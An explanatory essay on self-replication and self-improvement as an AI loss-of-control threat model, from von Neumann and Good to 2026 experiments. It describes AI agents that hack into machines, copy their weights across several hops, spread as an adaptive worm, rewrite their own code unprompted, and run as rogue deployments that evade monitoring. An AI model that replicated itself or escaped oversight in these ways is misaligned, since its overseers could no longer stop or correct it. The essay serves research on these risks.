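# Self-replicating and self-improving machines as a threat model: what it assumes about autonomy, goals and resources

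## The threat model in outline

Self-replicating machines produce working copies of themselves, and self-improving machines produce more capable versions of themselves. Writers on AI safety treat the two together because of a scenario in which machines with these abilities pursue their own growth, gather the resources they need for it, and escape human control. The idea is older than the electronic computer. For much of its history it concerned hypothetical factories and mechanical brains, but it now mostly concerns AI systems, which are software and can be as simple to replicate as copying a file to a second computer. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that some specialists regard loss of control over AI as implausible while others think it could end in human extinction. They attributed the disagreement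 to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

A threat model describes how a system's abilities and motives could lead to harm, and what conditions each step requires. Computer security engineers routinely write down what an attacker might want, which routes are open and what each would require. A threat model is not a prediction that the harm will happen. A bank's security staff may plan against a tunnel into the vault without expecting one, because they want to know how long the digging would take and whether anyone would hear it.

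An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers it has learned, stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model, so companies that sell access to their models guard it. An agent is a model that someone has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and set to work over many steps, choosing each action after it receives the result of the last. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, that developers use to train and run models. Nobody can run a copy of the weights without compute, and the largest models need many expensive chips just to load.

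### Six assumptions

The full scenario combines six assumptions.

1. **Copying.** Machines can make working copies of themselves, and the copies can make further copies.
2. **Improvement.** Machines can design more capable versions of themselves, or a more capable successor (a later system that an earlier one wholly or partly built).
3. **Autonomy.** Machines can keep acting over long periods without people to direct them.
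4. **Motive.** Machines have some reason to grow.
5. **Supply.** Machines can get the computers, money and energy that growth takes.
6. **Persistence.** People cannot stop them.

The boundaries between these assumptions are partly a matter of convention. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, getting them running on new compute, obtaining money or compute for more copies, and keeping that compute while evading human control. The last two fall under supply and persistence in the list above. Defining copying narrowly makes it easier to see that a machine might copy itself and then fail to pay for the copy's compute.

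In a hypothetical case, a delivery company gives an agent a cloud-computing account and the job of cutting fuel costs. The agent works for weeks with nobody reviewing its steps (autonomy). More computing time lets it compare more routes, so extra capacity serves its original goal (motive). It starts copies of itself on rented machines, and those copies start others (copying). One copy trains a modified version that plans better than the original, and that version takes over the work (improvement). The copies cover their bills by selling route plans to other firms (supply). An accountant eventually notices and the company closes the account, but by then some copies are running on machines that the company does not know about and cannot reach (persistence).

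This scenario doesn't require malice or even a wish to survive, but it does require every step. The copying stops when the budget runs out unless the system can get more resources. If the system has no motive to expand, the company has a good route planner that stays the same size. Cloud software already starts extra copies of a program when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. This isn't considered a threat because an operator sets the limits and can change them.

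### What a machine can do and what it tends to do

Most of the six assumptions concern what machines can do or what the world makes possible, while the assumption about motive concerns what they would do. This is usually described as the distinction between capability, what a system can do if it tries, and propensity, what it tends to try. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open most front doors on a street but has little propensity to do so.

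A propensity need not involve feelings or desires. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to loss of control by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. Researchers can likewise treat a propensity as the rate at which a system does something when it has the chance. They can test an agent's capability to copy itself by instructing it to do so. To measure its propensity, they have to give it an ordinary task during which it could copy itself, and count how often it does.

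*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI agents, states that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. Bengio and colleagues add a third requirement, a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. An agent with an internet connection and permission to spend money poses a different problem from the same agent with neither.

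METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses a version of this scheme based on means, motive and opportunity. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. Of the six assumptions, persistence was the least well met. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, so the finding may not hold much beyond early 2026.

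### Why the assumptions cannot simply be multiplied

The full scenario requires six assumptions to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Someone who gives the motive assumption a 5 per cent chance cannot consistently give the scenario more than 5 per cent, however sure they are of the other five.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, turned this idea into a measurement. They scored 13 AI models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so that a value near zero on any one lowers the total. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case only if it completed a harmful objective and a second model, acting as monitor, missed it. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models'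 average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Across individual pairings of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57. Capability alone did not account for the pattern, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, yet GPT-5.2 failed less often. The results give some support to the idea that the threat requires several conditions at once, but less than the 0.84 correlation suggests, because the definition of failure already required both the harmful act and the evasion, and 13 models is a small sample.

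The scores are also an index and not probabilities. Turning the six assumptions into a probability takes more care, as a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI progress continues for a decade; in the other, it stalls. Suppose too that, once we know which future we are in, the six assumptions are independent of each other, with these chances of holding:

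| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Progress continues | Progress stalls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Improvement | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Autonomy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Motive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Supply | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Product of the column | 0.136 | 0.0003 | 0.017 |

Anyone who multiplies the averages gets 1.7 per cent. That answer is too low by a factor of four. Five of the six assumptions rise and fall together, because a single underlying fact, how far AI progresses, drives all five. The correct method works out each future separately and then averages the results: half of 13.6 per cent plus half of 0.03 per cent, or 6.8 per cent. The general rule is

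P(all six) = P(copying) × P(improvement, given copying) × P(autonomy, given copying and improvement) × …

and so on down the list, with each probability taken on the supposition that the earlier assumptions hold. Somebody who knew only the averages, and nothing about how the assumptions hang together, could not narrow the answer beyond a range from 0 to 30 per cent. The ceiling is the figure for motive, the least likely of the six.

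Success at one step can also make another less likely. Agents that grow rapidly and buy a great deal of compute are easier to notice and give people more reason to intervene, so success at supply could make persistence harder. The estimate also depends on how many steps the analyst chooses. Any scenario divided into twenty steps, each given an 80 per cent chance and treated as independent, comes out at about 1 per cent, so a low product may reflect the number of steps more than the danger.

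No real values exist for such a table. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. The studies covered eight properties that threat models rely on, including autonomous replication, self-preservation and strategic deception. The reviewers rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", and they state that this grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. For autonomous replication, they found two studies with opposing results and rated the evidence "speculative". They did not model how the eight properties combine.

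Some of the six assumptions have substitutes, which makes the threat model harder to dismiss. A growing population of agents might not have to improve itself, because human developers already improve AI models for commercial reasons. Companies also run many copies of their models already, to serve customers. Harmful goals could come from more than one source too. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* describes a person who deliberately gives a powerful system a destructive goal, and a system that forms harmful subgoals while pursuing a goal its owners thought harmless. Refuting the second possibility would not rule out the first.

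How much the total changes depends on which assumption is dropped or replaced. In the invented table, removing the assumption of improvement raises the total only from 6.8 to 7.6 per cent, because improvement was nearly certain in the future where the other assumptions were likely. Doubling the chance of motive to 0.6, because a person might supply it, doubles the total to 13.6 per cent. A person's involvement also changes the problem, since police can arrest someone who sets agents loose, and the threat model then has to include that person's skill and money.

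### Losing control, actively and passively

The final harm in this threat model is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Researchers and governments word the definition differently and distinguish degrees of severity. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which excludes a chatbot that ignores an instruction.

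Loss of control can be active or passive. It is active when a system gets around or opposes human oversight, as the copies on unknown machines did in the delivery example. It is passive when people hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer oversee those systems or do without them. Uuk and colleagues name competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions among the causes.

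The delivery company could lose control passively even with a perfectly obedient agent. Suppose the company dismisses its human planners, the routes grow too intricate for anyone to check, and every rival does the same. The agent still stops on command, but nobody gives the command because the deliveries would stop too. This scenario requires a good deal of autonomy, which people grant willingly, and a weak form of persistence, in which the off switch works but using it is too disruptive. It doesn't require the machine to copy itself or have any motive. Passive loss of control can also help a system that is actively resisting shutdown, because a company that depends on its agents has a strong reason to delay shutting them down when something looks wrong.

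### Butler and Turing

Passive loss of control appears in one of the earliest statements of the idea. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had recently read Darwin. Butler argued that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. Machines would depend on people even for reproduction until they developed reproductive organs of their own, and he thought people might well help them do so out of self-interest. More men were already tending machines every day. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and if that was impossible, he wrote, human servitude had already begun. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces how Butler expanded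 the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited that novel in a radio talk. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, they would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Historians still dispute how much irony he intended. Neither Butler nor Turing explained how a machine could build a copy of itself, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann had taken up in the late 1940s. In 1965 Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good set out the argument that machines might design ever better machines.

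## Self-replication: what it is and what has been shown

In a lecture in California in September 1948, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann explained how a machine, like a living thing, could produce another as complicated as itself. The difficulty is that a maker apparently needs a full plan of its product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan, so each generation of machines ought to be simpler than the one before. In ordinary manufacturing, for example, a lathe turns out screws and table legs, which are far simpler than the lathe. After von Neumann's death, his colleague Arthur Burks completed the longer version, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

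### A machine that carries its own description

Von Neumann's self-replicating machine has four parts:

- The **constructor**, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from parts lying around it.
- The **copier**, B, takes any description and makes a duplicate of it.
- The **controller**, C, starts the constructor, then the copier, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.
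- The **description** is a coded list of building instructions, something like a punched tape. The description of a machine X is written φ(X).

When the first three parts receive the description of some machine X, they produce X together with a copy of its description:

(A + B + C) with φ(X) → X with φ(X)

X can be any machine, so it can be A + B + C itself:

(A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C)

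The two sides are now identical. The machine has made a copy of itself, and the copy has everything it needs to make another.

The scheme works because the machine uses the description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Without the copier, the constructor would have to build the new description too, so the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever. A machine might instead examine its own parts and copy those, but von Neumann thought it would probably disturb them in the process. Cells also use DNA in both ways. They read it to make proteins, and they copy it before they divide. Von Neumann described the arrangement five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

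The same scheme shows how a machine can build something more complex than itself. Add the plans of some further device, F, to the description:

(A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C + F) → (A + B + C + F) with φ(A + B + C + F)

The offspring has all of its parent's parts plus F, and it will pass F on. Von Neumann concluded that machines above some threshold of complexity can build their equals or something more complex, while those below it can build only simpler machines, so their line dies out. He never put a number on the threshold, and he admitted that he had no exact measure of complexity. He also noted that a random error in the description of F would produce a changed F that later generations would inherit, while an error elsewhere in the description would usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

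His argument shows that growth in complexity is possible, but not where the longer description comes from. Somebody has to write it, or random changes have to produce it. A machine that could write useful additions to its own description would be improving itself, which requires abilities that copying does not.

### Closure

Von Neumann placed his machine among ready-made parts of about a dozen types and set aside the question of who makes them. Replication becomes almost trivial if the surroundings supply enough of what the machine needs. In the 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose cut wooden blocks that could hook together in more than one way. When he put a hooked pair in a tray of loose blocks and shook it, the loose blocks joined in the same pattern. The pairs reproduced, in a sense, but Penrose had made all the blocks and shook the tray himself.

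Engineers use the word closure for how much of itself a replicator makes rather than takes ready-made from its surroundings. Closure applies to matter, energy and information, so a machine might make all its own parts and still depend on others for its instructions. Living things are not fully closed either. Humans, for example, have to get vitamin C from food because they cannot make it.

A replicator with low closure is easier to build and often quicker to copy, because its surroundings already provide what is hardest to make. It is also easier to stop, because people may be able to withhold whatever it takes ready-made. For the threat model, it also matters whether a replicator needs a given thing once or for every copy. Somebody has to write von Neumann's tape only once, since each machine passes a copy to its offspring, but every new machine uses up another set of parts.

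### Four cases

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. It fits von Neumann's scheme well, since computers both run the file and duplicate it. Almost everything else it needs comes from outside, including a host computer that will run whatever program reaches it and electricity that the host's owner pays for. Despite this low closure, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Such worms were limited instead by the fixed set of flaws each could use to enter other machines. The worm's author chose these in advance, and it could no longer spread once owners had repaired them.

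The lunar factory has much higher closure. A NASA study group designed it in the summer of 1980 to build a second factory on the Moon, and Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath edited the group's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). A "seed" of about 100 tons of equipment would mine the soil, draw power from sunlight, and make and assemble parts. The group cited estimates that manufacturing plants in space could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. The rest, which some engineers called "vitamin parts", included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The estimates are only a loose guide because they came from plans for plants that did not replicate, but they would mean importing 4 to 10 tons for each copy of a 100-ton factory.

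Strictly, then, the lunar factory would not replicate itself, because the second factory could not be finished without a delivery from Earth. It would still make far more of its own body than a worm does. For the threat model, the few per cent it cannot make matters more than the rest, because whoever ships the microchips can end the process by withholding them. The supplier may not always have that power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, describes a later plan for lunar industry, also unbuilt, whose designers would land a "sub-replicating system" and raise its closure in stages.

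In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could assemble almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines could sustain themselves on ordinary matter, they might spread faster than plants and bacteria and consume the living world. This danger became known as the "gray goo problem". It assumes a replicator that has nearly complete closure, moves about freely, finds its own materials and energy in nature, and carries all its own instructions.

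Drexler later argued that industry would have no use for a machine that could replicate in the wild. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix pointed out that molecular manufacturing is meant to make products, which a stationary factory can do. The factory could run on purified chemicals, power and instructions supplied from outside, and be unable to move about or feed on natural materials. It could also make another factory on an operator's order, so production could grow exponentially without any machine that could replicate in the wild. Phoenix and Drexler did not rule out grey goo, but they thought that building it would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They wanted a ban on anything resembling it, but regarded new weapons as the larger worry.

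If designers follow this advice, an accident becomes much less likely, but the argument is less reassuring about someone who wants a free-living replicator. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, applied the phrase "grey goo" to software after a programmer built a prototype of malicious code that ran on a language model already on the computer. The prototype needed some human help and worked only on high-end machines. Part of Phoenix and Drexler's reasoning applies to AI. Companies gain nothing from copies of a model that roam, because they meet demand by starting copies in their own data centres, much as an operator would order another nanofactory. The point about the difficulty of building a free-living replicator applies less well, because an AI agent requires suitable computers and a way into them, whereas a nanomachine would require inventions that nobody has made.

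The fourth case is an AI agent that copies itself to a second computer. That computer needs the model's weights, the program that connects the model to its tools (usually called a harness or scaffold) and the agent's instructions. The agent then has to install the software that runs the model and start everything up. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) define self-replication as the autonomous creation of a running, separate copy with the same functions, on a device the system can access. Duplicating the file is therefore not enough, since the copy must run and must keep working after the original stops.

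For this reason Pan and colleagues tested only models with open weights, which anyone can download. An agent that reaches its model through a company's servers can duplicate its harness any number of times, but the company can still turn off every copy at once. Two other arrangements also fall short of the definition, and both occurred in the 2026 experiments. An agent might install a different model from the one that runs it. It has then built a machine that is not a copy of itself, and what happens next depends on the installed model's abilities. Or an agent might copy only its harness, and the copy then sends its queries to a model elsewhere.

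### Tests before 2026

The early experiments mostly tested parts of the process. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Megan Kinniment and colleagues in the group that became METR wanted to know how close agents were to gaining resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. They built four simple agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from simple searches to installing an open-source language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and none attempted the whole process. The researchers warned that their tests could not rule out success by the next generation of models.

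Pan's group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole sequence. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they reported that agents built on two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. The 2025 paper extended the test to 32 systems, with ten trials each, and eleven succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

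The researchers told each agent to replicate but gave it no procedure. The agent had to transfer its weights and code, find and install missing software, and start both the model and the harness. A trial counted as a success once the copy responded to queries, so the trials tested only a single generation of replication. Some agents also succeeded when the target system lacked software, disk space or normal network access. Pan and colleagues also report cases of replication without an explicit instruction, but those are evidence about whether agents tend to replicate rather than whether they can.

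The target was a simulated computer that the agent already had the means to enter, which limits what the results can support. Starting a copy on a machine that its owner has made available shows skill in system administration. Pan and colleagues were still right to regard this as a real ability, since companies had reported that their own, generally stronger models could do only a few of the relevant subtasks. The Fudan group suspected that the harness explained part of the difference. Their harness required the model to plan three steps ahead and to state what was still missing. The group published it, whereas the companies had given few details of theirs.

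Sid Black and colleagues at AISI reached a more cautious conclusion in 2025. Using RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, they found no credible threat of self-replication from the models of the time, though they saw rapid improvement. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each. The models did well at navigating services that rent out computers, but worse at setting themselves up on new machines and keeping access to them. One task also tested whether an agent's copy could itself make a copy, which Pan's trials had not tested.

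### Copying with a break-in

The 2026 experiments no longer gave the agents a way into the target computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 trials run by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers instructed agents to gain control of a second computer, install a model and harness there, and check that the installation worked. The table gives the outcomes against the first target for seven of the models, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

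| Agent's model | What it had to install | Gained control of target | Working installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
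| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent because they got better at moving about 119 gigabytes of weights to another machine and getting them to run. The oldest of the three already broke into this easy target every time, so better break-ins don't explain the rise. An outside specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered this trajectory the new part of the results. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4.

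None of the Claude or GPT agents replicated itself, however. They could not reach their own weights, which are stored on company servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B, a model that succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. The 81 per cent figure therefore measures skill at building a replicator. Air and colleagues present it as an estimate of what open-weight models may manage once they catch up. Among agents that copied their own weights, Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that runs on a single data-centre chip, did best, succeeding 33 per cent of the time.

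The samples are small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide: about 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6 (36 runs) and about 22 to 47 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B (48 runs). The rates also exclude refusals. If refusals count as failures, the rate falls to 72 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 27 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33 to 15 per cent, because it refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of capability, especially for open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

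Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make copies. They set up four rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The agent copied itself to the second computer, that copy replicated to the third, and the next copy replicated to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment. This fully meets the definition of self-replication, but one completed chain doesn't establish a success rate. If each hop succeeded independently a third of the time, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, 9 per cent of second hops and 6 per cent of third hops produced a working copy, again excluding refusals.

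A person gave the order to replicate only once. Each agent then passed the original prompt to its copy, so the instruction was copied with the weights as part of the description. For every hop, the researchers had prepared another computer with a suitable chip, a single simple weakness and no defensive software, and had arranged for the same prompt to lead to it. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines that are reachable and have enough memory would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

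### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and partner institutions, built a worm that searches for targets and uses an open-weight language model to work out a different approach for each machine it finds. Earlier worms relied on a fixed list of approaches. They released the worm on a simulated company network of 33 machines, sealed off from the internet, in 15 runs of seven days each. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines per run and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm could spread even with a low success rate per attempt, because its copies kept returning to machines that other copies had failed to take over.

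The worm could rewrite its own program, and occasionally did so without any instruction to improve itself. Guan and colleagues therefore checked separately that each machine they counted was running a copy, rather than relying on the worm's logs.

In the main runs, the worm copied its harness but not the language model. The researchers had 30 chips to share among several simulated networks, so a common pool of them ran the model for every copy. A copy on a newly taken machine could act, but it depended on the pool for its reasoning. Even without this shortcut, most copies would have depended on other machines, since 28 of the 33 machines had no chip that could run the model. The design lets copies on weak machines send their queries to copies on strong ones. In a separate test on machines with their own chips, the worm installed the model and started a complete copy in 22 of 32 attempts,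 or 69 per cent.

The researchers also wrote tools to package the program, install what it needs and launch it, because the agent kept making mistakes when it tried to set up its software unaided. With these tools, the worm got a working copy onto 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. This can still count as self-replication, because the tools are part of the program and are copied with it, so somebody has to write them only once. Von Neumann's machine also has a copier that it did not invent. The borrowed chips are a more serious dependency, because every copy needed them to keep running.

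The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one weakness and none ran software to detect or resist intruders. The researchers also deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) judges the results to be stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation, and notes that isolating machines and repairing flaws would still cut off the worm's routes. This assessment seems right. Repairing any single flaw is less useful against a worm that devises its own approach, but the worm was not tested on a monitored network where most machines are well maintained.

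### Anthropic's trials on small devices

Both the Palisade agents and the Toronto worm relied on data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices instead. In their main trial, eight cloud computers imitated Android devices. An agent starting on one had to find the others, transfer its program and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

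The headline number makes this trial look closer to self-replication than it was. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) notes that the models had separate roles. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed a smaller model on the devices. The spread therefore depended on one machine that was not part of it. If somebody had switched that server off, the small models would have had to carry on alone, which no small model in the trials could do from start to finish.

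The devices also required no login. The researchers acknowledged that this made the results an upper bound and wrote that there is not yet "a full rogue replicator", as Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, made the same point more harshly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes his objections that the researchers left the machines open, explicitly told the agents to spread and used their own test software to launch them. The complaint about instructions applies equally to Palisade and Toronto, and it does not invalidate a test of capability. The open access matters more because it removes the step at which most of the Toronto worm's attempts failed, and a real replicator would face that step at every device.

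This criticism applies less to Zhou and Freeman's results on installation. In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware, some of which would have been unfamiliar to it. In another, small models left notes for later copies. According to Nolan, the success rate at the set-up task was 45 per cent in the first generation and reached as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The weights did not change. Later copies did better because they inherited longer instructions. Von Neumann's machine can also pass on a description with something added, but here the machines wrote the addition themselves. The gain is for one task, and 84 per cent is the best figure among the later generations, so it is too early to conclude that these machines improve as they spread. Still, a replicator's descendants can have a higher success rate than its first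 generation, so testing only the first generation can underestimate what they will be able to do.

Zhou and Freeman also forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these simplified tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may follow soon afterwards. In a separate demonstration, a larger model ran very slowly across 15 television boxes. This concerns the supply of computing power more than copying.

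### How strong is the evidence?

Uuk and colleagues published their review in October 2026, the same month as Anthropic's trials, but they stopped searching for studies in August 2025. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" based on two opposing studies, counting Pan and colleagues' 2025 paper as weak evidence for the ability and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. Under their rules, an even split produces that rating whatever the merits of the two studies.

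The two studies conflict less than the rating implies. Pan and colleagues found that agents could copy themselves to a machine they could access, while Black and colleagues found that agents were still poor at some of the other tasks that replication in the real world would require, such as keeping access to a machine. Both findings were probably correct, on the evidence of 2025.

The rating does not cover any of the three 2026 experiments, so it leaves out the agents that found their own way into a target, the copies that made further copies over several generations, and the gain from inherited notes. Under the reviewers' rules, a few more studies of about the same quality as Pan's would raise the rating to "weakly plausible". A higher rating would be hard to justify, because the review rated both earlier studies as needing caution on whether their results would carry over to real conditions,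 and the new experiments, which used undefended machines, have the same weakness.

The narrow assumption that a model can copy itself is no longer speculative. A small open-weight model has copied its own weights and harness to another computer, and its copies have done the same. Researchers have not yet tested whether such a chain could continue without someone preparing the next machine. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible research can ever produce strong evidence on the most dangerous abilities. In this case, a fully realistic test would require releasing a replicator onto other people's computers.

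## Self-improvement: machines that design better machines

Von Neumann showed that a machine can pass an added device on to its offspring, but he left open who would design the device. Good's suggestion was that the machine could do it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. With its unstated steps written in, his argument runs:

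1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on (unstated).
4. The gains do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next (unstated).
5. Machine intelligence would therefore rise explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

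Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine gains 10 points on some scale and each later gain is half the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never total more than 20 points, even though every machine designs a better one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent an explosion even after machines had taken over all the design work.

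### Who improves what

Writers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for several arrangements. In the most literal one, a system edits itself. A limited form of this has existed since at least 2025, when Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrote the code of its own harness and tested each new version on programming problems. Its score on one standard test rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The small models in Anthropic's replication trials did something similar by leaving notes for later copies. In both cases the weights stayed the same, so improvement was limited to what a fixed model could do with better tools and instructions.

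A system might instead train a successor. It would have to choose the data and methods, write the training code, run the computation and judge the result. AI companies were still working towards this in late 2026. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues report Clark's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could "autonomously build its own successor".

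In 2026, AI did part of the research at OpenAI, under human direction. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. People still chose the research priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to scale up, pause or release.

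People have more chances to intervene in some of these arrangements than in others. Training a new model at a company requires money, chips and approval, and managers can refuse any of them. An agent that rewrites its own harness may need nobody's approval, but the improvement is smaller.

### A simple model of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI progress could accelerate without any additional chips. The answer depends largely on one number, r, the return to software research. Let S be software quality, meaning how much useful work AI systems get out of a given stock of chips, and let R be all the research that anyone has done so far. Then

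S = R^r

so each doubling of cumulative research doubles software quality r times. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software then means more research per month, in proportion to S, and the loop closes.

Doubling S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but the software doing that research is twice as good. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

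2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

This ratio is about 0.89 when r is 1.2, and about 1.35 when r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few go as follows:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 10.7 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 9.5 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 12 | 39.4 |
| All five | 48 | 60 | 119 |

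Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. When r is 1.2, the equation implies that software quality would double infinitely many times within 110 months, or about nine years. No real system can do that, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much work however good the software is. The equation stops applying somewhere before that limit, and nobody knows how far away the limit is.

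### Do ideas get too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth would last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that defenders of runaway self-improvement have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The best-known example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

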